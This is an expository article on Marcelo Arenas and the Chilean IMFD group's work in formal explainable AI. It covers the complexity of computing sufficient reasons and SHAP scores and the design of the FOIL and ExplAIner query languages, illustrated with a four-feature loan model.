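# Marcelo Arenas and the Chilean research group on formal explainable AI

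## How database theorists in Santiago came to study explanations (to 2020)

Formal explainable AI (formal XAI) is research that computes explanations of a machine-learning model's decisions and backs each explanation with a mathematical guarantee, usually using logic. Since 2020, a group of researchers in Santiago, Chile, has studied how hard such explanations are to compute and has designed languages in which users can ask for them. The main figures are Marcelo Arenas, Pablo Barceló, Jorge Pérez, Leopoldo Bertossi and Bernardo Subercaseaux. Several of them came from database theory, the mathematical study of how to store and query data. Their common link is the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD). The group has no official name, and its authors vary from paper to paper.

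The group studies why a model gave a particular answer and whether anyone can be sure that the explanation is correct. Researchers have proposed many scores and other tools for answering the first question, but researchers in formal XAI also require an answer to the second.

### A loan and its explanations

Suppose a bank's model takes four yes/no features of an applicant: stable income (I), good credit history (H), low debt (D) and collateral (C). The bank approves the loan exactly when this rule holds:

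I AND (C OR (H AND D))

The rule is a simplification. *From Explanations to Queries* (Arenas 2025), a set of slides for a symposium talk, uses a decision tree over the same four features, and the rule agrees with the explanations in the slides. A model like this one, with yes/no features and a yes/no answer, is called a Boolean model. Four features make 16 possible applicants, and the bank approves five of them.

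The applicant who has all four features gets the loan. One way to explain the approval is to keep some of the features fixed, leave the others undefined, and see whether the answer can still change. Fixing I and C and leaving H and D undefined gives a partial instance, which is an input with gaps in it. The ways of filling in the gaps are its completions. This partial instance has four completions (good or bad credit history, low or high debt), and the bank approves every one. So {I, C} is a sufficient reason for the approval, because those two values guarantee approval whatever the others are. The literature also calls this a weak abductive explanation.

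The term includes "weak" because a sufficient reason may contain unnecessary features. {I, C, H} is also sufficient, for example, but it doesn't need H. An abductive explanation is a sufficient reason that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. This applicant has exactly two, {I, C} and {I, H, D}, because every sufficient reason must contain I (the bank rejects everyone without a stable income) and either C or both H and D.

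{I, H, D} has three features, and none of them is superfluous. Without D, for instance, an applicant with high debt and no collateral could match {I, H} and still be turned down. A *minimum* abductive explanation has the fewest features possible, which here is the two in {I, C}.

One can also ask for the minimum change required, which is the smallest number of features one must flip to change the answer. For this applicant it is one, because losing the stable income is enough to lose the loan. Losing only the collateral isn't, since the stable income, credit history and low debt are together still enough for approval. For somebody the bank has rejected, the minimum change is more like advice. An applicant with a stable income and nothing else needs only one change to be approved, which is to find some collateral.

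The guarantee applies only to the model. It can be proved that {I, C} is a sufficient reason under the bank's rule, but the proof doesn't establish whether the rule is fair or predicts well who repays.

### What it costs to be sure

With 16 possible applicants, a computer can verify any of these claims by checking every applicant, but 50 features allow more than a quadrillion possible inputs, too many to check this way. Whether a faster method exists is a question for computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input.

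A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether at most two flips can change the bank's answer. The flips themselves are the evidence, and a computer can check them by rerunning the model on the altered application. Finding the flips may be far harder than checking them. The hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete, are as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any of them.

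Answering some questions about explanations requires counting, unlike the yes-or-no questions above. In the loan example, if we fix only the stable income, the bank approves five of the eight completions. An applicant with a stable income would therefore get the loan with probability 5/8 if the other three features were decided by coin tosses. Counting eight completions is easy, but counting is hard in general. Problems as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true are called #P-complete (read "sharp-P"), and there is good reason to think they are even harder than NP-complete problems.

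Some questions put one search inside another, such as "Is there a set of at most three features such that, for every way of filling in the rest, the answer stays the same?" Naming the three features is no longer obviously good evidence, because checking them means going through every way of filling in the rest. The polynomial hierarchy sorts questions like this into levels by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate. NP is the first level, Σ₁. Questions that begin with "there is" and continue with "for every" belong to the second, Σ₂. The levels continue upward, and each is believed to be harder than the one below.

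NP-complete problems are still often manageable in practice, thanks to SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true, often quickly even when the formula is large. These solvers can also guarantee that an explanation is correct. To test whether {I, C} is a sufficient reason, we give the solver the formula "I and C hold, and the bank's rule fails". The solver finds no way to make it true, so no counterexample exists. For {I, H}, the same test returns a counterexample, the applicant with high debt and no collateral.

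### Arenas, Bertossi and databases that contradict themselves

Arenas's training had no particular connection to machine learning. According to Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile's *Marcelo Alejandro Arenas*, he received a degree in mathematics from that university in 1997, a master's in engineering sciences in 1998, and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Toronto in 2005. His thesis, *Design Principles for XML Data*, dealt with structuring documents in XML, a format for nested data. It won an honourable mention for the dissertation award of SIGMOD, the main professional body for database research. He returned to the Universidad Católica as an assistant professor in 2005 and became a full professor in 2017.

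His early papers, several of them with Bertossi, dealt with databases that contain contradictory records. Suppose a company's database should hold one salary per employee, but Ana appears twice, once with 900 and once with 1,200. There may be no way to tell which entry is wrong, so an alternative to cleaning up the data is to leave it unchanged and consider every repair, meaning every way of restoring consistency with as little change as possible. Here there are two repairs, one for each entry deleted. It is safe to answer that Ana earns more than 800, which is true in both repairs, but not that she earns more than 1,000, which is true in only one. ANID's *Marcelo Arenas*, the career record kept by Chile's National Agency of Research and Development, lists several papers on the subject, including *Answer sets for consistent query answering in inconsistent databases* and *Scalar aggregation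 in FD-inconsistent databases*.

A trustworthy answer holds in every repair, much as a sufficient reason, like the one in the loan example, holds in every completion. This logical similarity is not enough to say that one idea grew out of the other, but someone who had spent years studying trustworthy answers would not have found sufficient reasons strange.

According to Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez's *Researchers*, Bertossi holds bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in mathematics from the Universidad Católica, is an emeritus professor of Carleton University in Ottawa, and has concentrated on computational logic. The clearest teacher-student link within the group is between Arenas and Pérez, who finished a doctorate under him in 2011 on schema mappings, the rules for translating data from one database's structure into another's. ANID's list of Arenas's Chilean collaborators gives a count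 for each person, with Pérez highest at 20 and Barceló next at nine.

In between, Arenas worked on web data. His *Semantics and Complexity of SPARQL*, on the standard language for querying such data, won the best-paper award at the International Semantic Web Conference in 2006 and that community's ten-year award in 2016. From 2015 to 2018 he led an international task force on query languages for graph databases, which store data as a network of linked items.

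### The institute

IMFD started work in June 2018 with money from Chile's Millennium Science Initiative. Arenas was its director, and his deputy was Barceló, who also has a Toronto doctorate and was then at the Universidad de Chile. *Instituto Milenio Fundamentos de los Datos*, an article from the institute's early days by Miranda, its head of communications, lists Arenas, Barceló and Pérez among the associate researchers and Bertossi among the three senior ones. According to IMFD's *Transdisciplina para estudiar la complejidad de los datos*, Pérez also ran a unit meant to bring in data problems from government and business.

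The institute grew a little in its first two years. Miranda lists six universities, and the institute's own early count was 33 researchers. By November 2020 it had seven universities, 36 researchers, seven postdoctoral fellows and more than 100 students, according to Arenas and Barceló (2020) in *Chile's New Interdisciplinary Institute for Foundational Research on Data*. The Universidad de Chile and the Universidad Católica lead it. The other five are Concepción, Talca, Técnica Federico Santa María, Diego Portales and the newcomer, Adolfo Ibáñez.

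An undated Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile page, *Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data*, still lists Arenas as director. In place of Barceló, it lists as deputy Juan Reutter, who wrote a master's thesis under Arenas in 2009.

Computer scientists share the institute with statisticians, political scientists and communication scholars. In *Entrevista a Marcelo Arenas*, a 2020 interview, Arenas told Olmedo and Martínez that the institute mixed disciplines because computing and statistics alone would not be enough to answer questions such as how data affects society. Most of the interview was about COVID-19. The institute had joined a government panel to clean, anonymise and publish health data, but left because it never received the data. Arenas then wanted data whose processing outsiders could audit, so that anyone who doubted a figure could repeat the calculation.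 He was talking about death counts and did not mention classifiers.

### An explainability project with no logic in it

Explainable AI was one of IMFD's five flagship projects from the start, but the theorems of the institute's logicians do not seem to have come from that project. In Miranda's account, it was called "AI with explanation" and its target was deep learning, the training of large neural networks, where it is hard to determine why a network makes a particular inference. Its second aim was to find ways of steering training so that a network forms useful representations and doesn't just memorise patterns. Neither aim has much to do with abductive explanations.

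In 2020, Arenas and Barceló listed three lines of research under the explainability project. The first was visual question answering, in which a system answers a question about a picture and explains its reasoning in ordinary language. The second was visualization, particularly how different kinds of explanation affect the reliability of systems that recommend things or classify documents. The third was social media, where the aim was to explain when and why polarization and controversy arise. Their list does not mention logic or complexity, and the papers cited for the project are by members of the institute other than those who later wrote the formal work.

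Those authors also appear elsewhere in the same article. Arenas appears under the project on graphs and networks for a 2019 paper, written with three co-authors, on listing, sampling and counting the answers to a query. Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux appear under a project on query answering for a study of LARA, a language that combines the algebra of database tables with the algebra of matrices. Barceló and Pérez also appear there for a proof about what modern neural networks can compute, and Barceló for a paper on the logical expressiveness of graph neural networks, which take networks of linked items as input.

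These last papers seem to be the real link between database theory and the study of explanations. They examine what a neural network can express, as database theorists do for query languages. It is a short step from there to asking how hard it is to answer questions about the network. The institute had also held a workshop in Santa Cruz, Chile, in November 2019 to get database and AI researchers working on shared problems.

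Progress reports are selective, and this one may have lagged behind the research. The group's first paper on the complexity of explanations came out that same year. Still, formal XAI in Santiago appears to have grown out of the database work, alongside the official explainability project.

### What came over from databases

To a database theorist, a query is a formula with a blank in it, and its answers are the values that make the formula true when they fill the blank. "Which employees earn more than 1,000?" is a formula about an unnamed employee. The definition of a sufficient reason can be read the same way, which makes an explanation an answer to a query. The formula is *y is part of the input x, and the model gives every completion of y the same answer as x*, where y is the blank. If x is the applicant with all four features, the answers are the five sufficient reasons for the approval.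 Adding the condition *no smaller part of y would do* leaves two answers, {I, C} and {I, H, D}.

Follow-up questions are then easy to state. For example, one can ask whether either of these explanations would also explain the approval of someone identical except for high debt. {I, C} would, but {I, H, D} would not, since that person doesn't have low debt. In his slides, Arenas treats explanation as this kind of back-and-forth, arguing that no single notion of explanation suits every purpose. FOIL, the query language that the group published in 2021, is based on the same reading.

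Undefined features also had a precedent in database theory. Databases often have missing values, and theorists have long reasoned about them by considering every way to fill them in. The 5/8 in the loan example came from counting these completions. According to ANID's list, Arenas was working on *Counting Problems over Incomplete Databases* just before the explanation papers began.

The other habit was to ask how much harder queries become to evaluate as a language gains expressive power. Each feature added to a query language lets users ask more, but may also let them ask something that no computer will finish answering. *Counting beyond a Yottabyte*, one of Arenas's papers on SPARQL, warns in its subtitle that property paths, a feature of version 1.1 for following chains of links through the data, will keep people from adopting the standard. The first principle of G-CORE, a 2018 graph query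 language that members of the institute helped to design, was a careful balance between expressiveness and the complexity of evaluation. Miranda similarly describes the query-answering project as a search for languages that keep most of the power of existing ones but are easier to evaluate. By 2025 Arenas wanted the same balance in a language for explanations. It should have a simple declarative syntax, in which the user states what is wanted and leaves the method to the machine, and it should allow only queries that can be evaluated efficiently.

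## How hard explanations are to compute (2020 to 2025)

People who work with machine learning often call decision trees interpretable and neural networks opaque, usually without a testable definition. Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux proposed one in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). Arenas was not involved in the paper.

Their definition compares two classes of models on a given question about a model, such as "what is the minimum change required?" The first class is more interpretable for that question if answering it is computationally easier, meaning that the question belongs to some complexity class for the first class of models and is hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second.

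They compared three kinds of model. A free binary decision diagram works like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin, and no path tests the same feature twice. A perceptron gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer network passes the results of many such sums through further layers.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
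|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k flips change the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂-complete |
| Is this particular set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many completions get a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

(For coNP problems it is the "no" answers that have easily checked evidence. Here the evidence is a completion on which the model's answer changes.)

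If P ≠ NP, and if Σ₂ and #P are harder still, networks are strictly harder to explain than decision diagrams on every question, and harder than perceptrons on all but the last, which agrees with the folklore. Decision diagrams are easier to explain than perceptrons on some questions and harder on others. The NP-complete entry in the second row holds even for plain decision trees, the standard example of an interpretable model.

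Perceptrons and networks tie in the last row, but counting is easier for perceptrons in some respects. The count becomes easy to compute when a perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, and an efficient algorithm can approximate it whatever the weights are. Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate the count for networks.

### Why a few flips are hard to find

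For a decision diagram, a program can find the minimum change by working up from the leaves. At each node it records the fewest flips needed to reach a leaf with the opposite answer. To get this number, it adds one to the count for the branch the applicant would not have taken, then takes the smaller of the two branches' counts. For a perceptron, the program only needs to rank the features by how far flipping each one would move the total towards the other answer, then flip the top k.

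For networks, Barceló and colleagues showed that a fast method would also solve an old problem called Vertex Cover. Imagine a building with corridors that meet at junctions. Can k guards, each standing at a junction, watch every corridor from at least one end? This is NP-complete. A building with three junctions X, Y and Z, and a corridor between each pair, becomes the formula

(X OR Y) AND (Y OR Z) AND (X OR Z)

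where each variable means "there is a guard here".

The next step is to build a network that computes the formula. Each unit outputs max(0, total), so a negative total becomes zero. The unit max(0, 1 − x) acts as NOT. With m inputs, max(0, x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)) acts as AND, because it equals 1 only when every input is 1. NOT and AND together give OR. The construction takes polynomial time.

An input of all zeros represents a building with no guards, so the network outputs no. Changing the output to yes requires flipping zeros to ones until every corridor has a guard, so k flips are enough exactly when k guards are enough. In the triangular building, one flip is too few and two are enough. A polynomial-time algorithm for minimum change would therefore also find the minimum number of guards in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

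This construction needs only a few layers, so the table does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. To compare them, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, which treats k as a small number and studies whether running time can grow steeply in k alone. They used the W(Maj) hierarchy, a series of classes whose levels correspond to the depth of circuits made of majority gates. If each level is strictly harder than the one below, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, then for every t ≥ 1 networks with 3t + 3 layers are more interpretable than networks with 9t + 27 layers with respect to minimum change. The smallest case compares 6 layers with 36. The result also requires a limit on the number of digits in the weights.

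Barceló and colleagues presented the work as a check on whether a formal notion of interpretability matches a subjective one, and did not claim to have found "*the* right notion of interpretability". They noted that most definitions in the literature refer to people. Worst-case computing time is a poor proxy for human understanding, so the table does not show which models are "interpretable" to people. A person can read a tree with ten nodes but can't take in a perceptron with a thousand weights, even though one of the questions about trees is NP-complete and three of the four about perceptrons are easy for a computer. The table is still useful to people building explanation tools, who need to know which answers their tool can be relied on to compute for large models.

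### SHAP scores

Many practitioners want a number for each feature rather than a set of features. The SHAP score, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts with every feature random and fixes the features to the applicant's values one at a time. A feature's SHAP score is the change in the probability of a yes when that feature is fixed, averaged over all possible orders.

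The applicant has all four features in the bank's rule, I AND (C OR (H AND D)). If each feature is an independent fair coin toss, the probability of approval starts at 5/16. Fixing the credit history raises it to 3/8, then the income to 3/4, then the collateral to 1, and the low debt adds nothing. Averaging each feature's contribution over all 24 orders gives scores of 83/192 for income, 27/192 for collateral, and 11/192 each for credit history and low debt. The scores sum to 11/16, the difference between 5/16 and 1.

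The number of orders grows so quickly with the number of features that checking every order soon becomes impractical. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and Monet, 2021) gives a faster method for deterministic and decomposable circuits, which include d-DNNF circuits, provided the features are independent. The full version appeared in a journal in 2023.

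A circuit is decomposable if the inputs to each AND gate share no features, and deterministic if no two inputs to an OR gate can be true together. If a circuit has both properties, its probability can be computed by multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates. For example, part of the bank's rule is C OR (H AND D), which is true with probability 5/8. This form isn't deterministic, because an applicant can satisfy both sides, so adding 1/2 and 1/4 counts some applicants twice and gives 3/4. The equivalent form C OR (NOT C AND H AND D) is deterministic, and adding 1/2 and 1/8 gives the correct 5/8. Another equivalent form, (C OR H) AND (C OR D), isn't decomposable, because C is on both sides, and multiplying 3/4 by 3/4 gives 9/16 instead of 5/8.

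A SHAP score is a weighted average over every possible set of fixed features, but the weight of a set depends only on its size. So for each gate and each size ℓ, the algorithm adds up the gate's probability of being true over all sets of ℓ fixed features below it, and stores only the total. At an OR gate it adds the totals for the two inputs, after an adjustment if the inputs mention different features. At an AND gate it multiplies the total for size ℓ₁ on one side by the total for size ℓ₂ on the other, and adds up all the products with ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = ℓ. The algorithm runs once with the feature of interest set to yes and once with it set to no, and computes the score from the differences. The number of arithmetic steps grows with the size of the circuit times the square of the number of features. Decision trees convert to such circuits in linear time, so the result covers them too.

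Computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for general circuits that lack determinism or decomposability, because the scores can be used to count the inputs a circuit accepts, and that counting is #P-hard for these circuits. In the loan example, subtracting the sum of the scores, 11/16, from 1 gives 5/16, so the bank approves five of 16 applicants.

SHAP scores can be hard even to approximate. For formulas in DNF (an OR of ANDs), a fast randomized algorithm can approximate the number of satisfying inputs, but Arenas and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists for SHAP scores, even when each AND joins at most two features and there is no NOT. Fast algorithms also cannot reliably determine which of two features has the higher score, so they cannot reliably rank features. These results assume that randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems, which is a slightly stronger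 assumption than P ≠ NP.

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) reached an overlapping result at the same time. They proved that, for any model with independent features, computing SHAP scores and computing the model's average answer are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. Their method computes that average under several altered sets of feature probabilities, then solves a system of linear equations for the scores. Arenas and colleagues acknowledge that this implies their own main positive result, though their algorithm is more direct. Van den Broeck and colleagues also found that the scores are #P-hard to compute for logistic regression, and become #P-hard for very simple models once the features are no longer independent. They credit Bertossi and co-authors with an earlier proof, from 2020, that the scores are #P-hard for some models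 even with independent features.

Bertossi and León later applied the circuit algorithm to neural networks with binary values. They compiled the networks into circuits that the algorithm can handle and computed exact scores from those. If the counting problem is as hard as theorists believe, no general method can do this compilation quickly.

### Do the scores point at the right features?

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argued that SHAP scores can mislead, which would limit the value of computing them efficiently. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise, and they showed that exact SHAP scores can assign importance to irrelevant features. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one for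 Boolean functions with any number of variables.

The bank's rule is enough to produce the effect. The bank rejects the applicant who has a stable income but no collateral, a poor credit history and high debt. The rejection has two abductive explanations: no collateral and a poor credit history, or no collateral and high debt. Income is in neither, so it is irrelevant. Yet its SHAP score is 29/192, compared with −11/192 each for credit history and debt, and −67/192 for collateral. Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores therefore puts income above credit history and debt, which do help to explain the rejection.

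SHAP scores are meant to measure how a feature pushed the decision, not whether it belongs to a sufficient reason. Income's positive score correctly shows that it pushed towards approval. This is a fair defence of SHAP for someone who reads the scores with care, but many users see only a bar chart of the most "important" features. Huang and Marques-Silva proposed a different measure of importance that respects relevance and that they expect to be efficient to compute in some settings.

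The dispute does not affect the tractability theorem, which concerns how hard it is to compute the score as Lundberg and Lee defined it. But it does show that exact computation does not make the scores trustworthy, since the misleading scores are themselves exact. The critics were also in touch with the group, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) lists Bertossi among the colleagues whose discussions helped to motivate the work.

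A separate weakness is that the scores depend on how common each feature is. Suppose nine in ten applicants have a stable income, and each of the other features still has an even chance of being present. For the applicant with all four features, the score for income drops from about 0.43 to 0.09, while the score for collateral rises from 0.14 to 0.19 and becomes the highest. Neither the bank's rule nor the applicant has changed. In practice nobody knows the true frequencies exactly. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), by Bertossi and several co-authors, studies SHAP scores under this kind of uncertainty.

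### Explanations that hold with high probability

Sufficient reasons avoid these problems but can be too long to read. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an example with 1,000 features, where the first has weight 1,000, the others each have weight 1, and the threshold is 1,250. For an input with every feature present, the smallest sufficient reason has 251 features. Fixing only the first feature gives the same answer with probability above 0.999999.

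A δ-sufficient reason only has to keep the answer the same with probability at least δ when the other features are random. In the loan example, the probability of approval is 3/4 given {I, H} and 5/8 given {I} alone. If δ is 0.6, a stable income alone is a δ-sufficient reason.

For decision trees, the probability is easy to compute by adding up the contributions of the paths that lead to the right answer (Marques-Silva, 2022, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*). Choosing the features is the hard part. In 2021, Izza and colleagues asked how hard it is to find a δ-sufficient reason with the fewest features, and how hard it is to find one that contains no smaller δ-sufficient reason. They conjectured that the second problem has no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP.

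*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) settled both questions by proving that neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. For finding the fewest features, this holds for every fixed δ. The proof for the other problem needs δ to be part of the input, and the paper left open whether that problem is also hard when δ is fixed.

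The second result is more surprising, because when δ = 1 the problem is easy to solve by starting with all the features and dropping them one by one as long as the rest remain sufficient. When δ is below 1, this procedure can stop too early, because dropping one feature may lower the probability and dropping more may raise it again. Arenas and colleagues give a tree with three features in which the full input has probability 1, dropping any one feature lowers it to 1/2, and dropping all three brings it back up to 5/8. With δ = 5/8, the procedure keeps all three features, although none are needed. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza and colleagues (2022) compute explanations of this kind for decision trees and several other models. They call them "locally minimal", meaning that no single feature can be dropped.

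Two restrictions make the problems easier. In the first, every subtree shares at most a fixed number of features with the rest of the tree. An algorithm can then solve both problems in polynomial time by handling subtrees almost independently and combining the results. The second is monotonicity, which means that changing a feature from no to yes never turns an approval into a rejection. The bank's rule is monotone. For monotone trees, dropping features one by one works again, though finding the fewest features remains hard in general. For other trees, Arenas and colleagues translated the search into a formula for a SAT solver and tested this method on synthetic data and images of handwritten digits.

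Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, showed that even getting close to the smallest explanation is hard. As Subercaseaux and colleagues state his theorem, any polynomial-time algorithm will sometimes return explanations larger than necessary by a factor close to the number of features, unless SAT can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Kozachinskiy then joined the original four for the journal version (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025), which includes sharp results on approximation.

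Kozachinskiy's assumption lost the support of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, when AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of the formula problem, takes exponential time. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes subexponential time and also counts the solutions. Subexponential time can still be much longer than polynomial or quasi-polynomial time, so the refutation contradicts neither P ≠ NP nor Kozachinskiy's assumption. P versus NP remains open, and the results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so explanation tools will not run any faster.

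Linear models, which include perceptrons, have the opposite difficulty from trees. Choosing the features is easy, because one can rank them by how strongly each supports the answer and take them from the top. But computing the exact probability is #P-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm finds the size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason unless #P counting problems can be solved in polynomial time.

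Subercaseaux and colleagues got around this by loosening δ slightly. They argue that a customer who asks for an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants will hardly mind one that holds for 94.9997%. Their algorithm picks a random threshold within ε of δ, estimates probabilities by sampling completions, and adds features from the top of the ranking until the estimate passes the threshold. Sampling can go wrong only when a true probability lies very close to the threshold, and the random choice makes that unlikely. The algorithm returns a smallest possible explanation for some threshold within ε of δ. Its running time is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by ε²γ², where γ is the permitted chance of failure. A bank that must not overstate its guarantee can aim slightly above δ. The proof that the ranking works assumes that every feature has the same probability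 of being present, which is rarely true of real applicants.

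## One query language for many kinds of explanation (2021 to 2026)

People want different things from an explanation. A rejected applicant may ask what to change, while an auditor may ask whether any decision depends on gender. Researchers have mostly studied each kind of explanation separately and designed a different algorithm for each. *A Data Management Approach to Explainable AI* (Arenas, 2024) instead proposed a declarative query language, in which users state only what they want to know.

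Arenas argues that because no single kind of explanation suits everyone, the best answer often combines several, and a fixed set of algorithms cannot cover every follow-up question. In the slides for *A data management approach to explainable AI*, he adds that a query language gives the end user control.

The 2024 article sets out what such a language needs. Each kind of explanation should correspond to one fixed query that works on models of every size. Users should be able to combine explanations, and to filter them when a decision has many. Checking a proposed explanation and finding one should both be efficient. Arenas counts a query as efficient if a computer can answer it in polynomial time, with the help of polynomially many calls to a SAT solver if needed. He allows these calls because, if P ≠ NP, some explanations cannot be computed in polynomial time without them, even for decision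 trees. He considers this feasible because decision trees are small compared with databases.

### FOIL

Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, made the first attempt at such a language. They called it FOIL, for first-order interpretability logic. First-order logic builds statements with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for every". In FOIL the variables stand for partial instances, and there are only two basic predicates:

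- Pos(x) means that x has no gaps and the model accepts it.
- x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x has a value. y may also fill some of x's gaps.

With the loan features in the order I, H, D, C and ⊥ for an undefined feature, Pos(1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, ⊥, ⊥, 1) ⊆ (1, 1, ⊥, 1) are both true.

This is enough to define an abductive explanation. The first step is to define an input without gaps, which is one that nothing else extends:

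Full(x) = for every y, if x ⊆ y then y = x

The definition of a sufficient reason then becomes:

Sufficient(x, y) = Full(x) AND y ⊆ x AND for every z, if Full(z) AND y ⊆ z, then Pos(z) ↔ Pos(x)

(The sign ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false.) Finally, no smaller part of y may do the same job. Writing z ⊂ y for "z ⊆ y and z ≠ y", we get:

Abductive(x, y) = Sufficient(x, y) AND for every z, if Sufficient(x, z) then NOT z ⊂ y

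Users can now combine these formulas. If x₁ is the applicant with all four features and x₂ is the otherwise identical one with high debt, (1, 1, 0, 1), a query for an explanation common to both is

Abductive(x₁, y) AND Abductive(x₂, y)

and the answer is {I, C}. Putting NOT before the second half gives {I, H, D}, which holds only for the first applicant. Neither question needs an algorithm of its own.

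FOIL can also express a simple test for bias. Under this test, a decision is biased if changing only protected features would reverse it. If collateral were a protected feature, the approval of someone with only a stable income and collateral would be biased, but the approval of someone with all four features would not. Arenas and colleagues offer this test only as an example, since it misses many other forms of unfairness.

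They already knew in 2021 that some FOIL queries are hard. For example, it is NP-hard on decision trees to determine whether the missing values in a partial instance can be filled in so that the model accepts the result and would still accept it if any single feature were flipped. Under the bank's rule this is never possible, because every approved applicant would be rejected without the stable income.

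One remedy is to restrict the queries. If a query uses only "there is", or only "for every", a computer can evaluate it on a decision tree in polynomial time, but queries that use only "there is" cannot define Full. Adding Full and two similar predicates to the restricted language makes some queries NP-hard on trees again, although they all still take polynomial time on perceptrons. Another remedy is to restrict the models. Every FOIL query takes polynomial time on decision diagrams that test all the features in the same order on every path, if the number of nodes for each feature has a fixed bound.

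### Two limits of FOIL

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2023) proved two stronger negative results in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, which appeared at the KR conference in 2024.

FOIL cannot express a minimum abductive explanation, even if all the models are decision trees. It can distinguish an explanation with two features from one with three, so a formula written just for four-feature models could identify {I, C}. But no single formula can compare the sizes of explanations in every tree.

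To see why, take a model with two blocks of features that accepts an input if either block is all ones. For the input of all ones, each block is an abductive explanation. If both blocks have N features, the second block is a minimum explanation. If we add one feature to the second block, it is no longer a minimum explanation, because the first block is smaller. A correct formula must therefore distinguish the two models.

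The proof uses a game with k rounds. In each round, the first player picks a partial instance from either model, and the second player picks one from the other model. The second player wins if, at the end, ⊆ and Pos hold among the picks from one model exactly when they hold among the corresponding picks from the other. When N is large enough compared with k, the second player can always win, and a classical theorem then implies that no formula with quantifiers ("there is" and "for every") nested at most k deep can distinguish the models. Every formula has a fixed depth, so every formula fails on some pair of trees.

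The other result is that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query is hard for that level, again on decision trees. This is because FOIL allows "there is" and "for every" to alternate any number of times. For example, two players might take turns filling in blocks of features, one trying to make the tree accept the final input and the other trying to make it reject. A FOIL query can express "the first player has a winning strategy", and each extra turn can make that harder to decide. Using a tree makes the problem only one level easier, because it is easy to check whether every way of filling the last block leads to acceptance.

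A SAT solver can perform a single search but not an unlimited alternation of searches. Under standard assumptions, polynomially many solver calls cannot answer the harder FOIL queries, so FOIL does not meet Arenas's requirements.

### From FOIL to ExplAIner

The language therefore had to gain a way to compare sizes and lose some of its freedom to alternate quantifiers. For the sizes, Arenas and colleagues added a predicate x ≼ y, which means that x has at most as many defined features as y. Writing z ≺ y for "strictly fewer", a minimum explanation is now easy to define:

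Minimum(x, y) = Sufficient(x, y) AND NOT (there is a z such that z ≺ y AND Sufficient(x, z))

The language still needs ⊆, because neither predicate can define the other.

To control the quantifiers, the KR paper first let them range only over the nodes and leaves of a decision tree, which a program can list. It then allowed unrestricted quantifiers as long as the two kinds did not alternate. This worked, but only for trees. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, removed this dependence in July 2026 by replacing Pos with two predicates that apply directly to partial instances. AllPos(x) means that the model accepts every completion of x, and AllNeg(x) means that it rejects every one. In the loan example, AllPos is true of (1, ⊥, ⊥, 1), AllNeg is true of (0, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥), and neither is true of (1, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥). A formula for sufficient reasons then no longer has to range over completions:

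Sufficient(x, y) = Full(x) AND y ⊆ x AND (if AllPos(x) then AllPos(y)) AND (if AllNeg(x) then AllNeg(y))

ExplAIner has three layers. The **atomic layer** contains every first-order formula that uses only ⊆ and ≼. These formulas compare partial instances and do not mention the model. They can contain any number of quantifier alternations, yet each fixed formula takes only polynomial time to evaluate, because its truth depends only on a few counts. For example, comparing {I, C} = (1, ⊥, ⊥, 1) with {I, H, D} = (1, 1, 1, ⊥) gives one feature with the values (1, 1), two with (⊥, 1), and one with (1, ⊥). These counts show that {I, C} has fewer defined features but is not part of {I, H, D}. Arenas and colleagues translate every atomic formula into a statement about such counts that uses only addition and comparison. They then use a classical theorem to remove all the quantifiers.

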